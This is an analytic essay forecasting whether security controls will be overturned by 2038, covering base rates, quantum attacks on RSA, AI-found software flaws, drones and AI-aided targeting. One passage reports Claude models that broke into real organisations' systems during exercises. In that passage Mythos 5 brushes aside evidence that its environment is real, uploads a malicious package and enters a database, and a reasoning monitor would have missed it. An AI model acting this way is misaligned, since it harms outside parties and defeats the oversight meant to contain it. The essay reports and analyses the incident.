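There has been no such war since 1945, and some scholars, including the psychologist Steven Pinker, believe that war has become less likely. Braumoeller replied that the peace would have to last another 70 to 75 years before anyone could be confident of that. This is because such a long peace would not be very surprising even if war had not become less likely. By the formula, the chance of no great war in 81 years is 44 per cent at a rate of one a century and 19 per cent at two a century.

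The absence of a great war since 1945 is still some evidence that the risk has fallen. Suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the old rate of 2 per cent a year would continue or that nuclear weapons had cut it to 0.3 per cent. After 81 years without a great war, they should give the old rate only a 20 per cent chance of being right. They would put the probability of a great war in the next twelve years at 7 per cent, down from the 12 or 13 per cent they would have given in 1945 for the twelve years that followed.

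A great war and a transformation of security are different events. Krepinevich points out that navies accepted steel ships and long-range guns in the late nineteenth century, and governments later accepted the nuclear revolution, without a major war to convince them. A great war can also be fought largely with the weapons and methods of the last one. The base rate of war is therefore not a substitute for the base rate of new ways of fighting.

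### Events that have never happened

The simple count fails for anything that has never happened, because zero events in 70 years gives a rate of zero. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem: how confident should someone be that the sun will rise tomorrow, if all they know is that it has risen every day so far? He assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at the start all values of that chance are equally likely. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the probability of success on the next trial is then

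(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) suggests remembering this by imagining that the observer has already seen one extra success and one extra failure.

AI research is usually dated from a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2026 the field has gone 70 years without AGI. Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 72 chance for 2027. If AGI doesn't arrive that year, the chance for 2028 is 1 in 73, and so on. The chance of twelve more failures is

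71/72 × 72/73 × … × 82/83 = 71/83,

because everything in between cancels. The chance of AGI by the end of 2038 is therefore 12/83, or about 14 per cent.

The same rule can be applied to the use of a nuclear weapon in war, counting from after 1945. Eighty-one years without such use give a probability of 12/94, or 13 per cent, for the next twelve years. The proliferation specialists whom Tetlock questioned in 1997 gave 5 per cent for ten years, equivalent to 6 per cent for twelve. They knew a great deal about alliances, command systems and deterrence that Laplace's rule leaves out, so the difference isn't surprising.

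Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that people at Dartmouth using the rule would have estimated a 50 per cent chance of AGI in the first year and 91 per cent within ten. If they had counted months as trials instead of years, the ten-year figure would have been 99 per cent. After 70 years the choice between months and years hardly matters, but the rule's excessively high starting probability still inflates the estimate.

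Davidson's solution was to replace the initial 50 per cent with a more sensible number, 1/*N*, which he called the first-trial probability. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*), and the chance over the next *T* years is

*T*/(*N* + *n* + *T* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. A larger *N* means the observer thought the project was harder before anyone tried it. The chance of success within the first *N* − 1 years is 50%, so an *N* of 300 would have meant even odds of AGI by 2255.

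To choose *N*, Davidson looked at several reference classes and took none of them too seriously. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, with a median time of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that failed, so he used it to support a cautious 1/300 as well as an optimistic 1/50. He also assumed that two past technological developments had transformed work and society as much as AGI might. From this, giving more weight to years of faster progress, he calculated that AGI's yearly chance should be below 1/130. Mathematicians have solved well-known conjectures at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, but he doubted that building AGI resembles proving a theorem. He settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

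That central value gives a 4 per cent chance of AGI between the end of 2020 and the end of 2036. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a fixed percentage increase in researcher-years or in computing power. Both were growing quickly, so each coming year would contain more trials than an average past year, and the estimate rose to 8 per cent using researcher-years and 15 per cent using computing power. Combining the versions, and allowing some chance that AGI is impossible, he arrived at about 8 per cent by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent. Laplace's rule had given 20 per cent for the same period.

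Davidson called these priors "semi-informative" because they include a little common sense about how long ambitious projects take, but nothing about the state of AI. He imagined somebody isolated since 1956 who received only a yearly note on the number of researchers, the amount of computing and the fact that AGI had not yet been built. In 2021 he thought that leaving out the state of AI made his figures for the next few years too high, because the AI of the time was nowhere near AGI. The omitted evidence now suggests that the figures are too low. The LEAP panel's answers now imply just under 20 per cent by 2038, and Ege Erdil's imply close to half.

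### How the answer moves with the class

The table gives the chance of at least one event by the end of 2038. It also includes a rough count for computer security, for which none of these authors made a list. The internet's ancestor, the ARPANET, went into service in 1969. Early internet worms are a good example of attackers making old controls obsolete. Rented ransomware may be another, but many victims could recover using backups, an old control.

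| Reference class | Count | Chance by end of 2038 |
|---|---|---|
| Military revolutions since the 1300s | 10 in 700 years | 16% |
| Military revolutions since 1800 | 5 in 226 years | 24% |
| Military revolutions that undid a country's main protection | 4 in 700 years | 7% |
| Murray's larger revolutions | 5 in about 375 years | 15% |
| Upheavals in computer security | 1 or 2 in 57 years | 19% or 35% |
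| General-purpose technologies | 3 in 250 years | 13% |
| A large jump in one given technology trend | 0.001 a year | 1% |
| A large jump in at least one of 100 independent trends | 0.1 a year | 70% |
| Very big wars | 1 or 2 a century | 11% or 22% |
| Use of a nuclear weapon in war (Laplace's rule) | 0 in 81 years | 13% |
| AGI (Laplace's rule) | 0 in 70 years | 14% |
| AGI (Davidson's formula, *N* = 300, counting years) | 0 in 70 years | 3% |

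Philosophers call this dependence on the chosen class the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it arises in some form in every theory of probability that gives real guidance, not only in those that define probability as a frequency. He proposed treating all probabilities as conditional. A transformation by 2038 would then have one probability given Krepinevich's list and another given Murray's, and neither would be the true one. Hájek conceded that his proposal doesn't settle which conditional probability to act on.

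*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* offers some help to people who make many predictions at once. An insurer, for example, can check its probabilities against thousands of customers classified in many ways, and correct them wherever they fail. The article is less useful for a forecast about 2038, because that is an individual case, and statistical tools can't solve the reference class problem for individual cases.

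The question is whether defenders will have to replace their controls, so the first five rows of the table, which count overturned defences, are more relevant than those that count wars or record-breaking bridges. The four military rows range from 7 to 24 per cent, so about 15 per cent is a reasonable starting point for a military transformation. The figures for computer security are higher but much less reliable, since adding a single event nearly doubles them.

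### Hindsight, acceleration and new evidence

Krepinevich already knew which changes had mattered when he made his list. He also had to decide where one revolution ends and the next begins, and he counted tanks, aircraft and radio together as one. Splitting them into three would make seven revolutions since 1800 and raise the chance from 24 to 31 per cent.

Such choices can raise or lower the count, but their effects are limited. If only half of the ten revolutions really were revolutions, the 16 per cent falls to 8. If historians have missed as many as they found, it rises to 29. Hindsight therefore makes the base rate imprecise, but it's hard to see how it could hide a true figure of 1 per cent or 80 per cent. AI Impacts avoided some of the problem by using a numerical threshold for a large jump, although its researchers still chose the trends and judged which jumps were clear.

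A more serious worry is that the rate is rising. Technology changes much faster than it did in 1400, so an average over seven centuries could be too low. Davidson faced the same problem when he considered starting his count of years without AGI in 5000 BC. He weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, so the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 counted for only as much as 139 to 220 modern ones.

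Starting the count in 1800 solves most of this problem, and there is little sign that the rate has kept rising since. Grace reports that seven of the nine clear jumps since 1900, including some worth less than a century of earlier progress, had happened by 1960. Krepinevich lists no completed revolution after the nuclear one. If revolutions had continued at the rate of 1800 to 1945, there would have been only a 6 per cent chance of none in the 81 years since. Either the rate has fallen or the list is missing a revolution. A planner who still expects acceleration can double the rate since 1800, which gives about a 42 per cent chance of a revolution by 2038.

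People who follow AI closely also object that a count of events since the Middle Ages leaves out everything we know about the present. They are right, but a base rate is only meant to be a starting point. Forecasters can adjust it using Bayes' rule, by converting the probability to odds and multiplying the odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if a transformation is coming than if it isn't.

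| Starting probability | After evidence 4 times as likely if a transformation is coming | After evidence 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 23% | 88% |
| 16% | 43% | 95% |
| 24% | 56% | 97% |

The critics are right that the starting point hardly matters when the evidence is overwhelming, but when it is only strong, people who chose different reference classes will still disagree widely after seeing the same news. The evidence about AGI has moved some way towards overwhelming since 2021, because researchers can test directly what AI can do. Evidence about whether defences will hold is much more indirect, so forecasts about security should rely more on the base rate.

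### Revolutions without a jump

Many people imagine a military revolution as a sudden break in performance, as the atomic bomb was. The history of infantry weapons suggests that a break isn't necessary. Kott, Perconti and Leslie (2019), in *Discovering a Regularity*, collected data on more than 120 of them, from medieval bows to modern assault rifles. No single property improved steadily over the whole period. Bullets, for example, became lighter, and their energy rose and fell. The three researchers therefore combined four properties into one measure,

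*F* = 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ × *V*^2.0 × *D*^2.35 × *M*^0.61 × *R*^0.39,

where *V* is the speed of the projectile in metres per second, *D* the effective range in metres, *M* the projectile's mass in kilograms and *R* the number of shots a minute. They found that *F* closely follows

log *F* = 1.0 + 8.27 × 10⁻⁶ × (year − 1200)².

This is faster than exponential growth. On the curve, the doubling time of *F* fell from about 90 years in 1400 to about 23 years in 2000. By this measure, an American M27 rifle from 2008 is about 38,000 times as good as a longbow from 1180.

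Some of the smoothness comes from the method. Kott and colleagues had no independent measure of how much range matters compared with rate of fire, so they chose the exponents that made the weapons best fit a regular curve. A version with a change of pace in 1832 fitted slightly better on two of their tests, but they preferred the single curve because it is simpler and predicted better. They also tested whether someone using only the data available in 1800 or 1900 could have predicted later weapons. The average error was about 11 per cent, but this seems to refer to the logarithm of *F*. For a modern rifle, that would be a factor of more than four in *F* itself, so the trend is useful for planning but not precise.

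At least two of Krepinevich's revolutions, the infantry and gunpowder ones, show no obvious jump on this curve. By the formula, a hand-held gun from 1350, one of the first, was only about a sixth as good as the longbow of 1180, because it had a third of the range and fired one shot every two minutes. By 1455 the harquebus, an early long gun, was more than twice as good as that longbow, but the English didn't give up their bows until the 1560s.

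Muskets replaced bows partly because of their performance and partly because, as Krepinevich notes, an archer needed years of practice and a musketeer very little. Muskets were still slow to load. In the 1590s the Dutch solved this with a new drill, using much the same gun as before. Soldiers lined up in ranks, and one rank fired while the others reloaded. The tight squares of pikemen that had beaten cavalry then became easy targets.

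In his article for War on the Rocks, Kott goes further and argues that disruptions keep the long trend steady, which would mean that a smooth curve can include a series of revolutions. Each type of weapon improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then hardly at all. Smooth-barrelled guns overtook bows and levelled off between the mid-1600s and the early 1800s, when rifles took over. Without the rifle, the curve would have flattened. For a wider group of weapons that includes cannon and tanks, he found that the doubling time fell from about 60 years to about 15 around the 1830s and has stayed there.

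Steady progress in AI or computing is no evidence that today's controls will survive until 2038. A forecaster who watched only for sudden jumps would have noticed the atomic bomb but missed the Dutch musketeers and the German tank divisions of 1940. Tracking the new weapon and the old one separately would have been more useful. In 1400 guns were still worse than bows but were improving much faster, so armies should have started planning then to fight without archers.

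## What has already changed by the end of 2026

A base rate leaves out what people already know at the end of 2026. Researchers keep lowering their estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break today's encryption. AI finds software flaws faster than programmers repair them, and cheap drones have changed how armies fight in Ukraine. Each could overturn important controls by 2038, but some have progressed further than others.

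### Quantum codebreaking

A customer's phone and a bank's server have to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone might be tapping. They use public-key cryptography, in which anyone may know the key that locks a message but only the recipient has the key that unlocks it. In RSA, the best-known system, the public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who works out the primes can unlock every message locked with that key. In the RSA-2048 version, this product can have 617 digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). An ordinary computer can easily multiply the primes but would take far too long to recover them from the product.

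In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could quickly recover the secret prime factors that RSA encryption relies on. His method also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, a related system that Bitcoin uses to prove who owns a coin. According to *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026), a post by the quantum computing company Alice & Bob, this type of cryptography protects websites, banking, software updates and digital signatures.

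Shor's method looks for a repeating pattern. To factor 21, for example, one can start with 2 and keep doubling, recording only the remainder after dividing by 21. The results are 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the same six numbers repeat. Half of six is three, and 2³ is 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21. For a 617-digit number, the pattern is much too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can find its length efficiently.

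Encryption that uses one shared key, such as the AES standard, has no such pattern. The best-known quantum attack on it roughly halves the effective length of the key, so doubling the length restores the protection. Quantum computers instead threaten key exchange and digital signatures. An eavesdropper who recovers a shared key from the exchange can read everything the two computers encrypted with it.

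Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so a codebreaking machine needs many physical qubits for each reliable one. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that 20 million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 in eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the estimate to under a million, with a run time of up to a week. Pappalardo's *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) works out a layout for cat qubits, which strongly suppress one of the two main kinds of error. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) gives figures for both types of hardware.

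| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Conventional | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, May 2025 | Conventional | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | Conventional | 1 million | 2.66 days |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | Conventional | 3.18 million | 16.2 hours |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | Cat qubits | About 23,000 | 3.14 days |
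| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | Cat qubits | 51,703 | 13.5 hours |

The twentyfold fall between 2019 and 2025 came from better algorithms and error correction on much the same kind of machine. Since then, the estimated running time on that machine with a million qubits has fallen only slightly, from 3.10 days to 2.66. Most of the further fall comes from choosing different hardware, and nobody has built a cat-qubit computer close to the required size. Pappalardo also assumed that the kind of error that cat qubits suppress never happens. Under a less favourable assumption, the total rises to about 45,000.

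Elliptic-curve cryptography may be broken sooner. Pappalardo estimates that breaking Bitcoin's curve would take at most 30,000 cat qubits and one hour. The quantum-computer manufacturer IonQ estimates that a 256-bit curve would take 20,000 qubits and under 26 days.

All these figures depend on how often the qubits fail. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the usual optimistic error rate with the rates that superconducting hardware has achieved. The 90 per cent range for the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 then spans a factor of about forty, and its middle is several times the conventional estimate.

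Existing machines are far smaller. IBM's Condor chip of 2023 had 1,121 qubits. In 2025 physicists at Caltech held 6,100 atoms in place as qubits, but had not yet made them compute together. If the number of qubits on the largest chip doubled every year from Condor onwards, it would reach 23,000 in 2028 and a million in 2033. If it doubled every two years, the dates would be 2032 and 2043. But qubit quality also matters, and IBM has since concentrated on chips with fewer, better qubits.

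Experts now expect a codebreaking quantum computer sooner than they once did. In 2015 the mathematician Michele Mosca gave a one in seven chance that someone would break RSA-2048 by 2026 and a one in two chance by 2031. 2026 has come without a known break, which by itself lowers his chance for 2031 to 42 per cent. In a 2024 survey that Mosca and Marco Piani ran for the Global Risk Institute, 32 experts put the chance of such a computer within ten years at roughly 19 to 34 per cent on average. Ivezic (2026), in *Aaronson Warns*, reports the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that hardware experts now expect one around 2029. Those experts know the machines best, but they could still be wrong, as were the American contractors who knew their own technology and promised a working rail gun.

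Governments have set dates without waiting for agreement. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first three standards for quantum-resistant cryptography in August 2024. In a draft that November, it proposed discouraging the use of RSA-2048 after 2030 and forbidding it after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to have a plan by 2028, move their most important systems by 2031 and finish by 2035.

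### Mosca's inequality

An eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and keep them until a quantum computer can read them. Mosca turned this into a test. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the years it takes to change to new encryption, and *z* the years until the machine exists. There will be trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

When *x* + *y* − *z* is positive, it is the number of years' worth of messages that an eavesdropper could read while they still matter. The table starts from the end of 2026 and uses invented figures for three organisations.

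| Data | *x* | *y* | Years of messages exposed if the machine comes at the end of 2029 (*z* = 3) | Exposed if it comes at the end of 2038 (*z* = 12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's card numbers | 3 | 5 | 5 | None |
| A company's product plans | 10 | 5 | 12 | 3 |
| A clinic's medical records | 25 | 7 | 29 | 20 |

If the machine comes in 2038, the clinic's twenty years run from the end of 2013 to the end of 2033. Thirteen of those years have already passed, and the clinic can no longer protect the data from them. An organisation that finishes exactly on the 2035 deadline has a *y* of 9, so even if the machine doesn't come until the end of 2038, only data that can become public within three years is safe.

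For signatures on software updates, *x* is zero because an attacker needs the machine to forge one, so the only requirement is that *y* not exceed *z*. This is easier to meet, except for equipment such as satellites or cars whose signature-checking key nobody can replace, where *y* is the rest of the equipment's working life.

Nobody has shown that they can break RSA-2048, let alone done so at scale, but defenders have already started to replace RSA. It is therefore strained at most. If everyone finishes replacing it by 2035 and a quantum computer that can break it arrives later, RSA will go out of use without ever having failed.

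The best argument against this judgement is that for long-lived secrets the failure has already happened. If a hostile agency records a diplomat's message today, better encryption adopted later can't protect that copy. For a message that must stay secret until 2055, the argument is right if somebody builds the machine before then. The change to new encryption is therefore urgent for diplomats and clinics, but most of what RSA protects, including card payments and logins, doesn't have to stay secret for that long.

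### AI and software flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It gave the model to about fifty organisations that maintain important software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from May, reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

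Other counts also rose sharply. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* (2026) describes Epoch AI data on 21 large software makers and open-source projects. These organisations reported about 1,500 serious flaws in June, which Epoch AI put at more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI (2026) later revised that record from roughly 440 to 490, so 1,500 would be about three times the record. Epoch AI also notes that the counts are noisy because organisations differ in what they report.

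Repairs have not kept up with the discovery of flaws. Anthropic (2026) has a public dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. These are the totals as of 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms as real | 6,009 |
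| Reported to the software's maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 629 |

Maintainers had repaired 12 per cent of the reported flaws. Anthropic's May figure covered only serious flaws, of which maintainers had repaired 14 per cent (75 of 530), and the company expected many more repairs soon. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

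Critics doubt some of these figures. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models and objects to Anthropic's refusal to release details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared the company's dashboard with its detailed ledger about five months into the project and found 421 repaired flaws on the dashboard but 202 in the ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way.

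These criticisms lower the estimated number of serious flaws, but models still find possible flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. When Garrity wrote, Anthropic had counted 26,153 possible flaws and 421 repairs. By 2 November it had added about 11,800 possible flaws and 208 repairs, or about 57 new findings for each repair. Even if nine tenths of those findings were duplicates or trivial, the models would still be adding work more than five times as fast as maintainers finished it.

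The organisations that catalogue flaws are struggling too. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) reports that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database, run by the American government agency NIST, rose 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In April 2026, NIST stopped trying to add full details to every entry and now adds them only for the most dangerous flaws.

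The worst case of 2026 was in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that AI found two critical flaws in PHP before attackers did. But *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that a human audit had already found one of them in 2024. AI shortened the search for flaws, but human problems delayed the repair of this one by two years. PHP's small security team feared that any repair would break other software, and work on it stalled and restarted for months. An outside review by AI companies in August 2026 forced the team to act. The repairs came out on 21 October, and companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that day.

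### What attackers have done with the flaws

Attackers seem to have gained much less than you would expect from these numbers. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) examined 1,061 published flaws that AI had helped to find. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for all flaws. The number of published flaws rose 45 per cent from the previous half-year, but the number newly known to be under attack rose only 10 per cent.

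Attackers now exploit flaws sooner after they are published. The median time from a flaw's publication to its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, now tells government bodies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three days. Maintainers need two weeks on average to write a fix for a serious flaw, so a government body can meet the deadline only if a fix already exists.

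Hurried repairs also cause damage. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a run of failures between 11 and 17 November. Microsoft's email stopped working around the world, a network fault grounded American flights for more than four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a link between the outages or of a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its failure. But the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed the NSA's outage on repairs that followed the PHP warning, after which some systems did "not come back up". An attack on an unclassified CIA system, which became public later in the month, was a separate event.

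The outages are therefore poor evidence that attackers are winning. But they show why a hospital might hesitate to install a repair within three days, since a failed repair can stop its work just as an intruder can.

AI models have also broken into computers without a human attacker. In September, Anthropic (2026) published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security exercises. The testers told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. The models worked for 10 to 34 hours in each run. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database.

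Anthropic at first blamed this mainly on the faulty set-up. It now thinks Mythos 5 dismissed considerable evidence that its surroundings were real so that it could finish the task. In replays, the model usually carried on even when researchers made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when they removed all doubt. In a replica of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic found no sign that the models had hidden their actions or pursued goals beyond the exercise, and a search of 481 million transcripts found no other case as bad.

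The testers had left a way out open, so these models didn't need to talk their way out of confinement like the machine Vinge imagined. Still, the isolation of the test, the instructions and the checks before release all failed together, and the checks gave no warning of behaviour this severe. The company's new live monitors do catch such behaviour. Another of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because that reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

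AI that finds flaws has passed the first two levels, although the best evidence of use at scale comes from defenders. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months of operations by people who tried to use Claude for attacks, fraud and surveillance, but it can include only the misuse that Anthropic noticed. The main control, repairing software before attackers exploit it, is badly strained but has not been overturned, because attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries of flaws.

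There are serious reasons to doubt this judgement. Garrity's figures end in June, and attackers typically take months to use a flaw, so the figures may not yet reflect the many flaws discovered since April. More than 4,400 flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no known fix, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the leading ones. If attacks on these flaws rise sharply in 2027, "strained" will have described only the delay before attackers used them. The judgement is least certain for small organisations that depend on software made by volunteers.

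### Drones in Ukraine

Both armies in Ukraine use small, cheap drones that a pilot steers by video into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2025), a Royal United Services Institute report, attributed 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment to such drones. It also found that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. Many fail because the other side jams the radio link between drone and pilot.

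Engineers have responded with drones that trail a thin optical cable, which nobody can jam, and with software that steers the drone over the last stretch once a pilot has picked the target. Bondar (2025), who studied Ukraine's military AI for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reported that such software raised the share of successful attacks from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army needs about seven drones for each hit without the software and fewer than one and a half with it. The software also makes the pilot's skill and the radio link matter much less.

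Drones under human control are in use at scale. Software that guides a drone's final approach was spreading by 2025, but people still chose most targets. Weapons that search for and select their own targets were closer to the first level.

Drones have overturned at least one control. Armies used to protect vehicles with armour and by keeping them a few kilometres behind the front. Neither is enough now that a drone costing a few hundred dollars can find and destroy a tank well behind the lines. Bases much farther from the front are also less safe. In June 2025 Ukraine used 117 small drones against bombers parked at air bases deep inside Russia, including one base more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. Ukraine also made its drone forces a separate branch of the military in 2024, which meets Krepinevich's condition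 that armies reorganise around a technology.

On balance, drones have overturned the protection of vehicles near the front and made distant bases harder to protect. The measures that protect whole countries have held up better. Drones have not broken the stalemate on the ground or made nuclear deterrence or alliances useless.

The 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours is the best reason to doubt even the narrower claim. Egyptian soldiers with guided missiles destroyed so many Israeli tanks that commentators declared the tank obsolete. Armies then learned to send infantry and artillery with tanks to suppress the missile crews, and tanks stayed in use for another fifty years. Jammers, nets and interceptor drones might likewise protect vehicles today. But after several years of trying, neither side in Ukraine has made it safe again to mass vehicles near the front. Jamming a drone's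 radio link is the cheapest countermeasure, and it doesn't work against drones whose software can guide them without one.

### AI-aided targeting in Iran

AI helped to choose targets in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, a system built by the American company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds. If an officer needed half an hour to check each target, 21 officers would have to work around the clock to check them all in that time.

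One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press accounts that cite American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence against its software, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). By 26 November the Pentagon had not published its findings.

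Outdated intelligence can lead to deadly strikes without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the CIA blamed old maps. If an old database listed the school as a military building, human planners could have made the same mistake. AI might have contributed by putting the target on a list so quickly that nobody compared the entry with a recent photograph, or by making the identification look more certain than it was. We can't tell from the published accounts which of these happened. Even if a human made the final decision, AI could still have contributed, because someone who approves targets all day may be checking very little.

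The control at stake is human review of each target before a strike. AI-aided targeting is in use at scale, and the review is strained. The rate of 86 seconds a target is some evidence that review has become a formality, which would mean that the control has been overturned in practice. But planners usually prepare the targets for the first day of a war over months or years, and may have reviewed many of them long before. A similar rate in the fifth week, against targets that the system had found that morning, would be much stronger evidence. So would a Pentagon finding that officers had approved the school as a target without looking at a current image.

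### A failure with an exact date

Nobody can say when a quantum computer will break RSA, but everyone can know when older computers will lose track of time. Many of them count the seconds since the start of 1970 and store the count in 32 binary digits, one of which gives the sign. The largest number that fits is

2³¹ − 1 = 2,147,483,647,

which they will reach at 03:14:07 Universal Time on 19 January 2038. A second later the count will jump to its lowest negative value, and the computer will take the date to be 13 December 1901.

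The well-known repair is to store the count in 64 binary digits, which is enough for about 292 billion years. Most modern computers and phones already do this. Linux, the operating system inside many small devices, has supported 64-digit time on older types of processor since 2020. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, adopted it on nearly all of its remaining 32-digit systems in 2025.

Most of the remaining work is in places nobody checks, including factory controllers, building alarms and network equipment that no one updates, and databases that still store dates in the old form even when they run on new machines. Nobody has a reliable count of these systems. A device is at risk if its remaining life is longer than the 11 years and 19 days between the end of 2026 and the failure, so a lift controller installed now and expected to last fifteen years must already handle dates after the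 failure correctly. Some programs will fail early because they handle future dates, such as the last payment on a fifteen-year loan from this winter, which falls in 2041.

Mikko Hypponen, then chief research officer at the security company F-Secure, called the problem the "Epocholypse" in a talk that Dark Reading reported, and said of 2038, "I will guarantee you we will run out of time." Hypponen compared it with the fear that computers would fail at the start of 2000. Many people later mocked that warning, but Hypponen pointed out that little went wrong because programmers had done an enormous amount of work beforehand. Some faults did appear later, including wrong estimates of pregnant women's risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

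That guarantee seems too strong for phones and banking systems, which their owners regularly replace or update, and about right for equipment that people install and forget. The clock failure has not overturned any control and strains few of them yet. Even in 2038 it would mostly force owners to replace old devices with newer versions, so an alarm or an encrypted connection would still protect people in the same way.

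The case for taking it more seriously is that the affected devices will all fail in the same second, from the same cause. A failed device may also be unable to download the update that would correct its clock, because encrypted connections rely on certificates with a start date, and a device whose clock reads 1901 will reject every certificate as not yet valid. Somebody would then have to go and fix it by hand.
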